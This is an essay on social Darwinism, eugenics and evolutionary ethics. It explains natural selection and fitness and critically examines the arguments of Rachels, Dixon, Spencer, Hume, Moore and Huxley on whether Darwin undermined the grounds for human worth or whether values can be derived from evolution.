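# Social Darwinism, Eugenics and Evolutionary Ethics as a Failed Reinterpretation of Human Values

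## What Darwin changed and what the question is

Social Darwinism, eugenics and evolutionary ethics applied ideas about evolution to politics, human reproduction and morals in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. They flourished after the English naturalist Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, although the philosopher Herbert Spencer had set out much of his version some years earlier. Darwin's book explained the origin of species by natural causes alone. Until then, many educated people had believed that a creator designed each species for a purpose, and for many of them the worth of a human life rested partly on that belief.

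### Natural selection and common descent

The geologist Charles Lyell, whose judgment Darwin valued above anyone's, held the older view that an "Author of Nature" had created every species separately and fitted it to thrive in a certain region for a certain time (Radick, *Darwinism and Social Darwinism*, 2019). Darwin offered three ordinary processes instead. Individuals of a species differ slightly from one another (variation). Offspring tend to resemble their parents in these differences (inheritance). Organisms produce more young than can survive to breed, so individuals contend with hunger, predators, disease and each other (struggle). Those whose differences happen to help them leave more offspring on average, the offspring tend to inherit these differences, and over many generations the species changes. Darwin called this natural selection, by analogy with the farmer who breeds only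 from his best animals.

The peppered moth shows all three steps. It has a pale speckled form and a dark form, and a single gene determines which a moth inherits. By day the moths rest on bark, where birds hunt them. The dark form became common in Britain during the industrial revolution, when soot blackened the trees, and has declined fast since about 1970, as the air has become cleaner. In *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012) analysed the largest test of whether bird predation explains these changes. The biologist Michael Majerus ran the experiment in a garden near Cambridge but died before publishing it. Over six years he released 4,864 moths onto branches at night and noted which were missing a few hours after sunrise. Of the dark moths, 100 out of 342 disappeared (29%), compared with 963 out of 4,522 pale ones (21%). Through binoculars, he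 saw birds take about a quarter of the missing moths. Cook and colleagues estimated that a dark moth's chance of surviving a day was 91% of a pale moth's, with a margin of error from 84% to 97%. This small difference adds up because a moth lives for several days and every generation runs the same risk. In traps nearby, the dark share of the wild catch fell from 12% in 2001 to 1% in 2007.

Darwin's other main proposal was common descent, the idea that all species, living and extinct, descend from one ancestor or at most a few. Humans share this ancestry, and the apes are their close relatives.

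Neither idea involves a plan. The Harvard botanist Asa Gray, Darwin's chief defender in America, advised him to assume that the first step, the appearance of useful variations, was planned, but Darwin did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Darwinism* (2004) explains that, for Darwin, each variation has a cause, but the cause is unrelated to whether the variation will be useful to the organism. Dark moths, for example, did not appear in anticipation of soot. Selection does not prepare organisms for future conditions either, since it only keeps what works under present ones. The tree therefore branches irregularly, depending on which variations and surroundings happen to occur. When Lyell suggested that a "creative power" must have helped to bring about human intelligence, Darwin answered that if his theory needed such additions he would "reject it as rubbish".

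None of this rules out a designer, and Gray continued to believe in one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* makes the narrower claim that, after Darwin, nobody can infer a supernatural cause from an organ that looks designed, such as the eye, on the grounds that nothing else could explain it. Darwin's followers disagreed about whether he had removed teleology (explanation by purpose) from biology or revived it. But the best argument for a designer no longer worked, and many readers stopped believing in one.

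### What fitness means

"Fit" is a word of praise in ordinary English, but in biology fitness is expected reproductive success in a given environment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* examines one standard definition, which is roughly that organism *x* is fitter than organism *y* in environment *E* if *x* has a better than even chance of leaving more offspring there than *y*. Fitness in this sense is a tendency, so a very fit animal may leave no young because of bad luck.

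The definition of fitness is still in dispute. Biologists use the word in more than one sense, as the geneticist Orr (2009) points out in *Fitness and its role in evolutionary genetics*. One difficulty is that fitness depends on how steady the number of offspring is, as well as on its average. Suppose that one organism and each of its descendants has two offspring every year, while in a rival line the number alternates between one and three. Both lines average two, but over any two consecutive years the first multiplies by four (2 × 2) and the second only by three (1 × 3).

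For the history of ideas about human worth, the important part of the definition is *E*. Walton and Stevens (2018), in *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, pinned artificial moths with pastry bodies to lichen-covered trees in unpolluted woodland. After 48 hours, about 64% of the pale moths and 43% of the dark ones had survived. But in a model of bird vision, the dark form matched plain bark more closely in brightness, so how well a dark moth is hidden depends on the tree.

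*Fluctuating selection* summarises a similar reversal among the ground finches of Daphne Major, a small island in the Galapagos. A drought in 1976 and 1977 favoured plants with large, tough seeds, which only birds with unusually powerful beaks could eat, and within two years the finches' beaks had become measurably deeper. Heavy rain in 1983 brought back small, soft seeds, which gave smaller beaks the advantage, and within a few years the finches' beaks had returned to roughly their original size. Which beak is better depends on what is growing on the island.

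Fitness cannot serve as a ranking of merit. It measures only how many descendants an organism can expect in a given environment, and the ranking can change when the environment does. Concluding that an organism matters more because it will probably leave more offspring requires a further assumption about value. Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" made that assumption easy to miss, because "fittest" sounds like praise. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, pressed Darwin to adopt the phrase because "natural selection" led some readers to picture Nature as a deity who chooses.

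### Three movements

Social Darwinism is the view that competition and the survival of the fittest should govern society. The people who used the name were mostly critics, and hardly anyone claimed it. In practice, the view means leaving competition alone and removing whatever softens it. Spencer's *Social Statics* (1851), an early statement of the idea, argues that if the state withdraws, some people will work harder and become stronger, cleverer and more moral, and the rest will die. Spencer also expected the survivors to pass these improvements on to their children. That is the theory of the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, and it differs from natural selection, in which useful differences do not have to come from effort.

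Eugenics is the programme of improving human heredity by encouraging some people to reproduce and discouraging or preventing others. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton promoted it from 1865 and named it in 1883. He feared that civilised life, by sheltering people from struggle, let harmful hereditary tendencies build up. A social Darwinist could share this fear but would oppose having anyone manage breeding, as eugenists proposed. Radick concludes that eugenics is in one sense a form of social Darwinism and in another an alternative to it, and adds that Darwin himself moved between the two ways of talking without distinguishing them.

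Evolutionary ethics is the philosophical attempt to derive or justify moral standards from facts about evolution. By itself it recommends no policy. Spencer also made this attempt and, at least as the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore read him, held that whatever promotes survival in the struggle is best. The term is often used for a more modest project as well, which is to explain how humans came to have a moral sense. Darwin tried to do this in *The Descent of Man* (1871), where he suggested that tribes with many loyal and sympathetic members would defeat tribes with few. Such an explanation may be true without settling what people ought to approve of.

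### When the belief under a value falls

A person's ontology is the set of things and kinds of things they believe exist. Someone who stops believing that species were designed and comes to believe that they evolved has gone through an ontology change. This causes trouble if the person's reason for holding a value was a belief they have now given up. The wiki of the online forum LessWrong calls this an "ontological crisis", and its human example is a believer who loses faith in God and whose goals suddenly seem obsolete or senseless. The entry assumes that such a person must rebuild their preferences to fit their new view of the world, but rebuilding is only part of what can happen.

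Suppose the value "every human life has worth" was based on the belief that God made humans for a purpose. If that belief fails, four things can happen to the value.

- It stands unchanged. People go on treating every life as having worth and offer no new reason, perhaps because the old one had never done much work.
- It gets a new ground, which is regrounding. Every human life has worth, people now say, because every human being can suffer, or because everyone has hopes and plans of their own.
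- It moves to a new object. Worth now belongs to survival, reproductive success or hereditary quality, and individuals have it in so far as they contribute to these. This is remapping onto fitness. People may still speak of the worth of human life, but the word "every" has dropped out.
- It goes altogether. If nobody intended human beings, the thought runs, then no human life has any worth, and there is nothing to put in its place.

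Gray belongs under none of the four, since he fitted design into the new theory and so kept his old ground. Regrounding can be hard to tell from remapping, because a new ground may cover fewer people than the old one did. If human life has worth because humans can reason, the worth of a newborn child or of a person with a severe mental disability is open to argument, though nobody set out to exclude them. A practical test is whether the people who do worst by the new standard still count as much as anyone else. If they count for less, the value has been remapped, not just regrounded.

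Someone who remaps worth onto fitness may sincerely believe that he is only reinterpreting an existing value by restating it in the terms of a new ontology. If human beings had mattered because they stood at the summit of creation, and creation turned out to be a long process of selection, then perhaps they mattered as its most successful product, and the most successful among them mattered most. A less charitable account is that people who already looked down on the poor, or on the subjects of their empires, found in evolution a respectable way of saying so. The questions are whether those who tied human worth to fitness, struggle or heredity were reinterpreting a value in light of a new picture of the world or defending old interests with a new theory, how far wrong they went, and what corrected the error.

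### Three tests

A theory reinterprets a value if the value changed after the theory and because of it. Dates settle the first condition. Spencer's *Social Statics* appeared eight years before the *Origin* and cannot owe anything to it, although Lamarck's theory was already in circulation and might have had the same effect. Galton began to write on hereditary improvement six years after the *Origin*, so he passes that test. Showing that the theory caused the change takes more evidence, for instance that he held a different view earlier, or that people who knew the theory changed their values while comparable people who did not know it kept theirs. In a later letter, Galton thanked Darwin for relieving him of "the intolerable burden" of superstition. The letter is evidence that the book changed what he believed about design, but much weaker evidence that it changed whom he admired.

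Rationalisation means using a theory to defend a preference or interest that predates the theory and does not depend on it. The main test is whether the preference came first. It also helps to ask whether the preference outlived the theory, since someone who drops the argument but keeps the conclusion was probably never relying on the argument. Evidence of rationalisation does not rule out reinterpretation. Existing contempt can become harsher, or lead to a programme of action, when a new theory seems to support it. The theory is then partly responsible for the harm, even though it did not create the contempt.

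A value has drifted when both its earlier holders and later, better-informed critics would reject what it has become. The test needs both groups. If rejection by the earlier holders were enough, every moral change would count as drift, including the abolition of slavery, which many earlier moralists would have opposed. If the later critics decided alone, the test would show only that those who prevailed disapprove of those who lost. The critics' better information also matters, because a critic who knows more about how heredity works is in a stronger position than one who merely has different tastes.

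However we define the earlier values, it is hard to say how far people later moved from them. Many Europeans who professed in 1850 that every human life has worth were also comfortable with conquest and the workhouse, and Spencer already described in print, with approval, a society that let its weaker members die. The later change in values looks much smaller when compared with what people tolerated than with what they professed.

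## Philosophical argument: did Darwin remove the grounds for human worth?

In 1850, people usually had a reason for what they professed about human worth. An educated Christian in Britain or America could say that living things are plainly the work of a designer, that God made human beings in his own image, or that only humans can reason. Whether Darwin removed these reasons is a philosophical question, and the answer is different for each.

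### The older case for human worth

The English clergyman William Paley gave the best-known version of the argument from design in *Natural Theology* (1802). Paley wrote that someone who finds a stone on a heath may suppose it has always lain there, but someone who finds a watch must conclude that it had a maker, because its springs and wheels work together for a purpose that someone must have intended. He argued that the parts of an eye also work together for a purpose, so the eye must have had a maker too. He thought that a watch able to produce other watches would only increase our admiration for the maker of the first one.

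Paley's design argument supports the existence of a designer but does not establish human worth. Paley found contrivance in birds and insects too, so design alone gives no reason to rank people above insects. The special place of humans came from the Book of Genesis, in which God makes man in his own image and forbids murder for that reason. Design supported human worth indirectly, by giving people evidence outside scripture for a God who makes things on purpose.

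Dixon (2007), in *Darwinism and Human Dignity*, follows the American philosopher James Rachels in explaining how the appeal to reason grew partly out of the appeal to God's image. If humans carry the image of God, some part of them must be divine, and theologians who had read Aristotle identified that part as reason. Secular philosophers could later appeal to reason without appealing to God. For example, a follower of Aristotle can argue that the good of anything depends on its function, that acting rationally is the function unique to humans, and that the human good therefore lies in acting rationally.

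### Rachels's argument

Rachels used the term "doctrine of human dignity" for the traditional view that human life has a special, unique value and non-human life has relatively little. In *Created from Animals* (1990), he argued that Darwin had removed the reasons for believing it. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The doctrine has two main supports, the belief that God made humans in his image and the belief that only humans are rational.
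2. The first support requires a God who actively designed humans, and the world as a home for them. Darwin gave good reasons to doubt that anyone did this.
3. The second requires that no other animal can reason. Darwin gave good reasons to think that some can.
4. Any other trait that might set humans apart will probably fail in the same way, because evolution works by small steps and we should expect to find the trait in other animals to some degree.
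5. So the doctrine has lost its support.

Rachels claimed that Darwin's theory undermines the doctrine that humans have special worth, not that it entails the doctrine is false. He accepted that evolution and religion are logically compatible. Suppose a museum attributes a painting to Rembrandt because of the signature, and a chemist then discovers that someone added the signature in 1900. The museum has lost its reason for the attribution, but it has not learned that Rembrandt didn't paint the picture. To establish that, it would need further evidence, such as a pigment in the original paint that nobody made until after his death.

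Probability theory makes the distinction exact. Let D be the hypothesis that someone designed living things, and let E be the existence of intricate organs such as the eye. By Bayes's rule,

odds on D given E = odds on D before E × P(E | D) / P(E | not D).

Suppose, for illustration, that a reader of Paley starts at even odds on whether there is a designer, and thinks eyes are a hundred times more likely with a designer than without one. The existence of eyes then raises his odds to 100 to 1, or a probability of about 99%. Natural selection raises P(E | not D), the probability of eyes without a designer, because it explains how they could arise without one. If he now thinks eyes are about equally likely either way, he returns to about even odds. He has lost Paley's evidence for design without gaining any evidence against it. To drop below even odds, he would need evidence that is less likely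 with a designer than without one.

Darwin told Asa Gray in 1860 that he could not believe a good and all-powerful God had deliberately created wasps whose young feed inside living caterpillars. People had raised this problem of suffering long before anyone thought of natural selection. If the argument succeeds, it shows that there is no benevolent designer, whereas explaining the eye by natural selection shows only that a designer is unnecessary.

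### Replies about design

In Dixon's restatement, Rachels's second step is that Darwin's theory gives good reasons for thinking a purposive explanation of nature "quite improbable". The explanation of the eye does not support so strong a claim. It removes Paley's evidence for a designer, but the probability of a designer then depends only on the reader's other evidence, and is very low for a sceptic and very high for someone who believes on the authority of scripture.

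Nobody in the 1860s knew what caused variation, which left room for Gray's idea that useful variations were planned. Darwin answered in 1868 by comparing variations to stones that have fallen from a cliff. A builder uses them to put up a house, choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches and flat ones for the roof. The shape of every stone has a cause, but nobody would say that the cliff broke up as it did so that the builder could have his arches. Darwin also asked whether God had made the pigeon's crop and tail feathers vary so that fanciers could breed grotesque pigeons.

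The comparison is a good argument against the idea that we can see guidance in the variations themselves. It does not show that there is no guidance, since a God who foresaw the house could have arranged the cliff.

The Princeton theologian Charles Hodge took the opposite view from Gray. Radick reports that Hodge's *What is Darwinism?* (1874) presented Darwinism as an atheist and materialist worldview, at a time when Huxley and other professional scientists were trying to drive talk of an "Author of Nature" out of science. Hodge objected to the denial of design, but he did not think belief in evolution was atheistic in itself. By his definition, Gray was an evolutionist but hardly a Darwinian.

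Hodge and Rachels both hold that if Darwin was right, there is no good place left for a designer of the kind the Bible describes. Rachels accepts Darwin's theory and so gives up the designer, while Hodge is certain of the designer and so rejects the theory. Logic alone cannot decide between them, because both inferences follow from the same conditional. The evidence for natural selection, of which the peppered moth is a small part, has weakened Hodge's position. A believer today who accepts this evidence has to deny that Darwin's theory leaves no good place for such a designer, as Gray did.

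There are several ways to deny it, and Rachels's requirement of an active designer makes some of them easy to overlook. God might have chosen the laws of nature knowing that they would eventually produce creatures able to reason and love, without caring whether these creatures descended from apes. Or the image of God might lie in the soul rather than the body. Pope Pius XII took this view in 1950, when he allowed Catholics to discuss the evolution of the human body as long as they held that God creates each soul directly. Or the image might be a standing God confers on humans, as adoptive parents give a child they did not conceive a full place in the family.

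Rachels could respond that such possibilities only show that evolution is consistent with the belief that humans were made in God's image, which he had already granted, and that any reason to think one of them is true must come from elsewhere, such as revelation. That seems right, but it limits his conclusion. His second step succeeds against someone who believed in a designer because of the evidence in nature. Someone who believed for other reasons faces a problem but has no strong reason to stop believing. There were many such people. Radick notes that attempts to reconcile Darwinism with spiritual life were common in the nineteenth century and have remained so.

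### Do only humans reason?

The third step depends on evidence about animals, much of which Darwin collected himself. He kept earthworms in pots and watched them drag leaves into their burrows, usually by the pointed tip, which is the efficient way to plug a hole. To test whether this was blind instinct, he gave them leaves from plants that did not grow in their region and paper cut into various shapes. The worms coped with these too, apparently without random trial and error, so Darwin concluded that they had some intelligence. He also repeated an account of monkeys that were given sugar lumps wrapped in paper. Sometimes the packet held a wasp instead, and after a single sting the monkeys held each new packet to their ears to check for movement before opening it.

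Dixon accepts that some animals reason, but points out that this conclusion depends on Darwin's definition of reasoning as finding suitable means to an end. Many philosophers who based human dignity on reason meant the more demanding ability to ask whether an end is worth pursuing at all. A monkey that checks for wasps has found a better way to get sugar, but nothing in its behaviour suggests that it wonders whether it should want the sugar.

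Rachels meant his fourth step to block this kind of retreat to a more demanding trait. He argued that even morality has its beginnings in other animals. He cited experiments at Northwestern University Medical School in which most rhesus monkeys went hungry when getting food meant hurting another monkey. A monkey was more likely to hold back if it had earlier been hurt in the same way. Rachels concluded that humans may have far more reason and conscience than other animals, but that these are differences of degree, so any line drawn between them will be arbitrary.

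A difference of degree can still matter a great deal. A surgeon and someone who has taken a first-aid course differ in their degree of medical skill, and we let only the surgeon operate. Rachels needs the further claim that no degree of any capacity could justify giving humans a special status, and the gradual course of evolution does not establish that.

### Dixon's defence of human dignity

Drawing on Darwin, Dixon answers the fourth step by trying to find a line that is not arbitrary. His "difference in kind principle" concerns a capacity X that is possible only when another capacity C reaches a certain degree D and combines with a further capacity C′. Having X and lacking X are then different in kind, even though C comes in degrees. Similarly, the concentration of methane in air can rise gradually, but a spark will light the mixture only once the concentration passes a certain level.

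Darwin's account of conscience fits this pattern. Social instincts make an animal reluctant to harm its group, and intelligence lets it compare what it did with what it might have done. Dixon's example is a hungry man with no money who steals food. When he steals, his hunger is stronger than his concern for the community. But his hunger passes once he has eaten, while his social instincts persist, so he looks back with the regret that Darwin identified as conscience. Darwin believed that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience if its intellect became nearly as well developed as ours.

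Darwin thought that dogs have "something very like a conscience", and some apes might come closer still, so Dixon does not claim that conscience alone makes humans special. He applies the principle a second time, arguing that conscience combined with a high degree of reason produces the ability to create institutions for moral reasons, including laws, schools and impartial systems of punishment. These institutions support people who already want to act well, help those who do wrong and regret it, and restrain those who feel no regret. As far as we know, no other animal creates such institutions.

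Dixon agrees with the traditional doctrine of human dignity that human life has special value, but he rejects its claim that other life has little value. Institutions that express conscience have to respect whatever has moral value, and Darwin showed that animals also have many valuable capacities. Human dignity therefore depends partly on how humans treat other species.

The philosopher Michael Bradie, whom Dixon quotes, doubted that any such project could succeed. He warned that anyone determined to find a difference between humans and animals will find one, but that the choice looks circular or self-serving without something like the image of God behind it. Dixon answers part of this objection by explaining how his chosen difference could arise from capacities that animals share. He still has to say why building institutions gives anyone a higher moral status, and Darwin is not much help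 here. Darwin called "disinterested love for all living creatures" the noblest attribute of man, but that expresses admiration and gives no argument, so Dixon turns briefly to Kant for one.

A second difficulty is that some people take no part in moral institutions or have no conscience. Dixon admits that they lack the capacity on which he bases human dignity, and adds that any account based on a capacity will face the same problem. He answers that because most humans have the capacity, it is useful to make policies that treat every human as though they did. People who lack it may have other morally important capacities, such as the ability to feel, but these do not set them apart from animals. Those who do worst under Dixon's standard therefore count as much as anyone else in practice, but not in theory.

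### Dignity without design

Immanuel Kant argued in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) that something has a price if we could accept an equivalent in exchange for it, and a dignity if nothing could replace it. In his view, persons have dignity because they can recognise a moral law and choose to act on it. His argument does not mention how persons came to exist, and it would apply to any rational being, whatever its ancestry. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) also refers to dignity without naming a creator.

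One passage near the beginning of the *Groundwork* does rely on purpose in nature. Kant assumes that every organ suits its function, observes that instinct would make us happy more reliably than reason does, and infers that reason must exist for something other than happiness. A reader of Darwin should reject the assumption but can still accept Kant's account of dignity, which appears later and does not depend on it.

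Darwin's theory does not show that moral judgement is only a social instinct and that nobody really acts on principle. If it did, it could threaten Kant's theory in another way. Rachels himself thought that Darwin's description of a moral agent was broad enough to suit both Kantians and utilitarians, who judge actions by their effect on the general welfare. Darwin does create a problem for Kant's view that we owe nothing directly to animals, and Dixon thinks that no one who takes our kinship with animals seriously can accept it. Kant's theory also has the same difficulty as Dixon's with newborn children and people with severe mental disabilities, but it already had that difficulty in 1785, before Darwin's theory existed.

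Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, proposed a ground for worth that excludes far fewer people. In 1789 he wrote that moral concern for animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. Newborns and people without a conscience can suffer too. Bentham's ground does not need a designer, and common descent strengthens it because our close animal relatives probably feel pain much as we do.

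### Moral individualism

Rachels proposed replacing the idea of human dignity with moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics and not on the group it belongs to. If we treat two individuals differently, we have to point to a difference between them that is relevant to that treatment.

Which differences are relevant depends on the treatment in question. A university may admit a human student and refuse a chimpanzee because the chimpanzee cannot read. But being unable to read does not lessen pain, so it does not justify a laboratory in hurting the chimpanzee and sparing the student. Where a human and an animal would suffer equally, moral individualism gives their suffering equal weight, which rules out much of what people do to animals in farming and research. For killing, Rachels distinguished between being alive and having a life,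 with memories, attachments and plans, and he thought that a creature with a richer life loses more by dying. On this view, killing a chimpanzee is worse than killing a shrimp, and killing a typical human is usually worse than either.

The same reasoning applies within our own species. A human being who has permanently lost consciousness no longer has a life in Rachels's sense, and an infant with very severe brain damage may never have one. Moral individualism protects their lives less than the older doctrine did, although any pain they feel counts in full. Its grounds for human worth therefore cover fewer human beings, at least where killing is concerned, and many people would see that as a reason to reject it. They can also object that some obligations do not depend on the individual's characteristics, such as a mother's obligation to rescue her own child before a cleverer one.

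### How much was lost

After Darwin, the argument from design failed as evidence for a purposeful creator, and anyone who had based their belief on it needed another reason or had to give the belief up, as Galton did. Christians who believed that humans are made in the image of God because they trusted scripture could go on doing so. The claim that only humans can reason became much harder to defend in its simple form, although the claim that only humans reflect on how they ought to live survived. Darwin's theory barely weakened Kant's and Bentham's grounds for human worth.

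For an individual, the loss could be much greater than this suggests. A churchgoer in 1860 who had never read Kant could not immediately draw on his argument, and might well have felt that human life had lost its only foundation. Other grounds for human worth existed, but that does not show that people found them, or found them quickly.

None of this supports judging human worth by fitness. Rachels's argument narrows the gap between humans and other animals, which is a reason to think better of animals but not to think worse of some humans. Removing the designer also removes the only figure who could have meant survival to be a test of worth. If nobody set up the struggle for existence to find out who deserves to live, surviving it does not prove that the survivors deserve to live. People who claim to have given up purpose in nature contradict themselves if they treat them as meant to win.

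The loss could most plausibly lead to a ranking of people through the idea that human worth depends on reason. If reason comes in degrees, then perhaps some people are worth more than others. But this danger is much older than Darwin. Aristotle defended slavery by arguing that some people have only enough reason to follow the reasoning of others. And a ranking by reason would still not be a ranking by fitness. Newton and Kant would rank near the top for reason but low for fitness, since neither had children.

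## Philosophical argument: can values be derived from evolution?

Kant's and Bentham's grounds for human worth survived Darwin, but neither came from science. Herbert Spencer tried to supply a scientific one in *The Data of Ethics* (1879). He wrote in the preface that moral rules were losing the authority of their supposed sacred origin, and that few things could be more disastrous than the death of one moral system before a fitter one had grown up to replace it. He expected his principles to agree with much of ordinary morality, and predicted that religious critics would resent the agreement. Darwin did not prompt this attempt to give morality a new foundation, since Spencer dated the project to 1842, seventeen years before the *Origin*.

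### Spencer's argument

Spencer defined conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends, and thought it had evolved along with bodies. A microscopic pond animal swims at random until it starves or something swallows it. A cod can look for food and flee from danger, but only at short range, and it has to lay a million eggs for two of the young to reach breeding age. An elephant detects food from far off, cools itself in rivers, sweeps away flies with a branch and warns the herd of danger. Spencer measured progress by multiplying the length of a life by its breadth, or the amount of activity in it, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing much less.

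Spencer also measured how evolved conduct is by its effects on other lives. In his view, conduct is more evolved if it raises offspring well, but it remains imperfect while creatures live at each other's expense, as a hawk does when it feeds small birds to its young. The most evolved conduct would let all people complete their lives without hindering others, and they would help each other do so. Spencer thought that only permanently peaceful societies could reach this stage. The ideal he described in 1879 was cooperation rather than victory in a struggle, although in 1851 he had argued for leaving the weak to die.

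His argument from evolution to ethics runs as follows.

1. Conduct evolves, as bodies do.
2. More evolved conduct preserves life better, in the agent, the agent's offspring and other people.
3. Life is pleasant on balance.
4. Conduct is good if its total effects on everyone are pleasant, and bad if they are painful. **(This premise carries the value.)**
5. So more evolved conduct is better.

The claim that life is pleasant on balance describes how living creatures feel, and someone could accept it without approving of anything. The argument's only value judgment is the claim that pleasant effects make conduct good.

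Spencer acknowledged that calling life-preserving conduct good rests on an assumption "of extreme significance", since people who think life is a misfortune should condemn whatever prolongs it. But he claimed that pessimists and optimists both judge life by whether it brings more pleasure than pain. He also asked whether anyone would count theft as a crime if having their pockets picked filled people with joy and brightened their prospects.

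The pickpocket example is good evidence that pleasure and pain matter to morality, but it does not show that nothing else matters. Someone who never learns that his friends despise him may enjoy his life as much as someone whose friends are sincere, yet many people would much prefer the sincere friends. Some optimists and pessimists also judge life by what people achieve or know rather than by its pleasures. Spencer's premise is a serious moral position, but he was wrong to think that everyone already held it.

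### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), the Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that writers on morals begin with statements about what is the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then suddenly switch to what ought to be the case without explaining the change. He argued that if we examine a deliberate murder from every side, we find passions, motives, intentions and thoughts, but we find its wrongness only when we look at our own feeling of disapproval.

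In an example that resembles natural selection, Hume described an oak whose acorn grows into a sapling that gradually overtops and kills the parent tree. He argued that the sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer to the parent he kills, yet nobody blames the sapling, so the wrongness of the murder cannot consist in that relation. Most people would object that the murderer chose to kill. Hume answered that a choice is only a different cause of the same relation, which is not very convincing, because intentions usually affect our moral judgement. But the example still works against anyone who hopes to derive values directly from nature, because we cannot learn from botany which tree should have won the competition for light.

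The logical form of the objection is that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. The logician Arthur Prior found technical exceptions in 1960. For example, "tea-drinking is common in England" entails that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. But this conclusion is true simply because tea-drinking is common in England, so it gives nobody a reason to shoot anyone, and a useful moral conclusion still needs a moral premise.

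At the end of his second chapter, Spencer wrote that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes more peaceful and cooperative, although he had argued only that such conduct is more evolved. He supplied the missing premise in the third chapter, with the claim about pleasure. Hume's objection therefore defeats any attempt to derive values from evolution alone, but it does not defeat Spencer's full argument, which relies on the value of pleasure. Bentham had defended that value ninety years earlier, and Spencer used evolution only to work out how to bring pleasure about.

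This also means that his basic standard does not attach worth to fitness. If the goodness of an act depends on the pleasure and pain it causes, a sick child's pain counts as much as a healthy child's.

### Moore's naturalistic fallacy

G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) contains the most famous attack on Spencer's ethics. Moore held that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define in other terms, just as nobody can explain yellow to someone who has never seen a colour. He called the mistake of identifying goodness with some other property, such as being pleasant or being more evolved, the naturalistic fallacy. He did not object to saying that pleasant things are good, but he denied that "good" means "pleasant". Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is a different problem, which concerns whether moral conclusions follow from factual premises.

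His main argument for this is in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of the book. Given any definition of "good", such as "what we desire to desire", we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire a certain thing, and this is a real question. If the definition were correct, we would only be asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire that thing, and Moore thought it obvious that we have nothing so complicated in mind. Likewise, someone who knows that a form of conduct is more evolved can sensibly wonder whether it is good, so "more evolved" and "good" do not mean the same thing.

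The open question proves less than Moore hoped, because two expressions can differ in meaning and still refer to the same thing. Before chemists discovered what water was made of, people could sensibly ask whether it was made of hydrogen and oxygen, since "water" does not mean "hydrogen and oxygen". Goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property. But chemists needed experiments to show what water was. Anyone who identifies goodness with being more evolved needs comparable evidence, and the history of animals does not provide it.

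In *Naturalistic Ethics*, the second chapter, Moore accused Spencer of omitting the most essential step in his proof, a reason to think that more evolved conduct is better. This is a fair criticism of the sentence about "ethical sanction" but not of Spencer's whole argument, because Spencer gave a reason a few pages later and drew attention to it. Moore knew this, and admitted that Spencer's main view was hedonism, which holds that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Yet Moore insisted that the fallacy had influenced Spencer, and suspected him of making the same mistake about pleasure by treating "good" and "pleasant" as synonyms. Spencer's language is loose enough to allow this reading, but he also argued for his premise by comparing opposing views and imagining reversed effects, which would be strange if he thought it true by definition. His premise may be wrong, but he did not commit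 a fallacy by stating it openly.

Moore's better objection is that Spencer's conclusion does not follow from his premises. Let *L* be the quantity of life that a way of living produces and *p* the average pleasure per unit of life, so that the total pleasure is *L* × *p*. Spencer's premise that life is pleasant on balance means only that *p* is greater than zero. The following example compares two ways of living, using illustrative numbers.

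| | Quantity of life (*L*) | Average pleasure (*p*) | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and busy, barely enjoyable | 800 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Shorter and quieter, very enjoyable | 400 | 0.5 | 200 |

A hedonist must prefer the life with more total pleasure, even if a longer and busier life is more evolved by Spencer's measure. Spencer can say that adding pleasant years to a life makes it better if everything else stays the same. But to conclude that more evolved conduct is better in general, he has to show that it always brings more total pleasure, which is much harder to show than that life is worth living. Otherwise he must count the quantity of life as good in itself, which means giving up hedonism.

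### Huxley against the struggle for existence

T. H. Huxley, an anatomist and Darwin's best-known public defender, gave *Evolution and Ethics* as a lecture at Oxford on 18 May 1893. He had disagreed with Spencer's politics in print since 1871. Huxley accepted that moral feelings had probably evolved, but he argued that immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. He also argued that learning how we came to prefer kindness to cruelty gives us no better reason to prefer it than we had before, just as explaining our sense of beauty would not make a sunset any more or less beautiful.

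This is Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" again, and evolution also produced both sides of every moral conflict. Spencer can reply that theft is worse than philanthropy because it causes more pain, but then he is appealing to pain rather than evolution.

Huxley also doubted that evolution always brings progress. *Jungle versus Garden*, an account of his disagreement with Spencer, includes his 1890 remark that natural selection may work towards degradation, as it has in some parasites. A parasite that has lost the limbs and senses of its ancestors leads a narrower life than they did. Spencer's claim that evolution tends towards longer and fuller lives is therefore not true of natural selection in general, even if it describes the line from fish to elephants.

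Huxley went further and argued that social progress means checking the struggle for existence at every step, and that goodness requires conduct "in all respects" opposed to what brings success in that struggle. He thought people should restrain themselves and help their fellows, and that society should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

As a moral programme, this is attractive, but the opposition is overstated. A mother who feeds her children does what natural selection favours and also what morality asks of her. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 how selection can favour costly help as well. A tendency to help relatives spreads if

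*r* × *b* > *c*,

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the relative, both counted in expected offspring, and *r* is the degree of relatedness. Full sisters have an *r* of ½. If a woman gives up one expected child and her sister gains three as a result, then ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and the tendency spreads. For a half-sister, *r* is ¼ and the result is 0.75, so it does not.

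Kinship is only one route to cooperation, and the Russian anarchist Peter Kropotkin had already answered Huxley with many examples of animals that help each other. Huxley himself admitted in a note to the lecture that, strictly speaking, the ethical process is part of evolution. But Hamilton's rule also shows why evolution is a poor guide to morality. Someone who sees a half-sister drowning does not think she has half a full sister's claim to rescue. What selection favours is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so we should neither imitate it nor automatically do the opposite.

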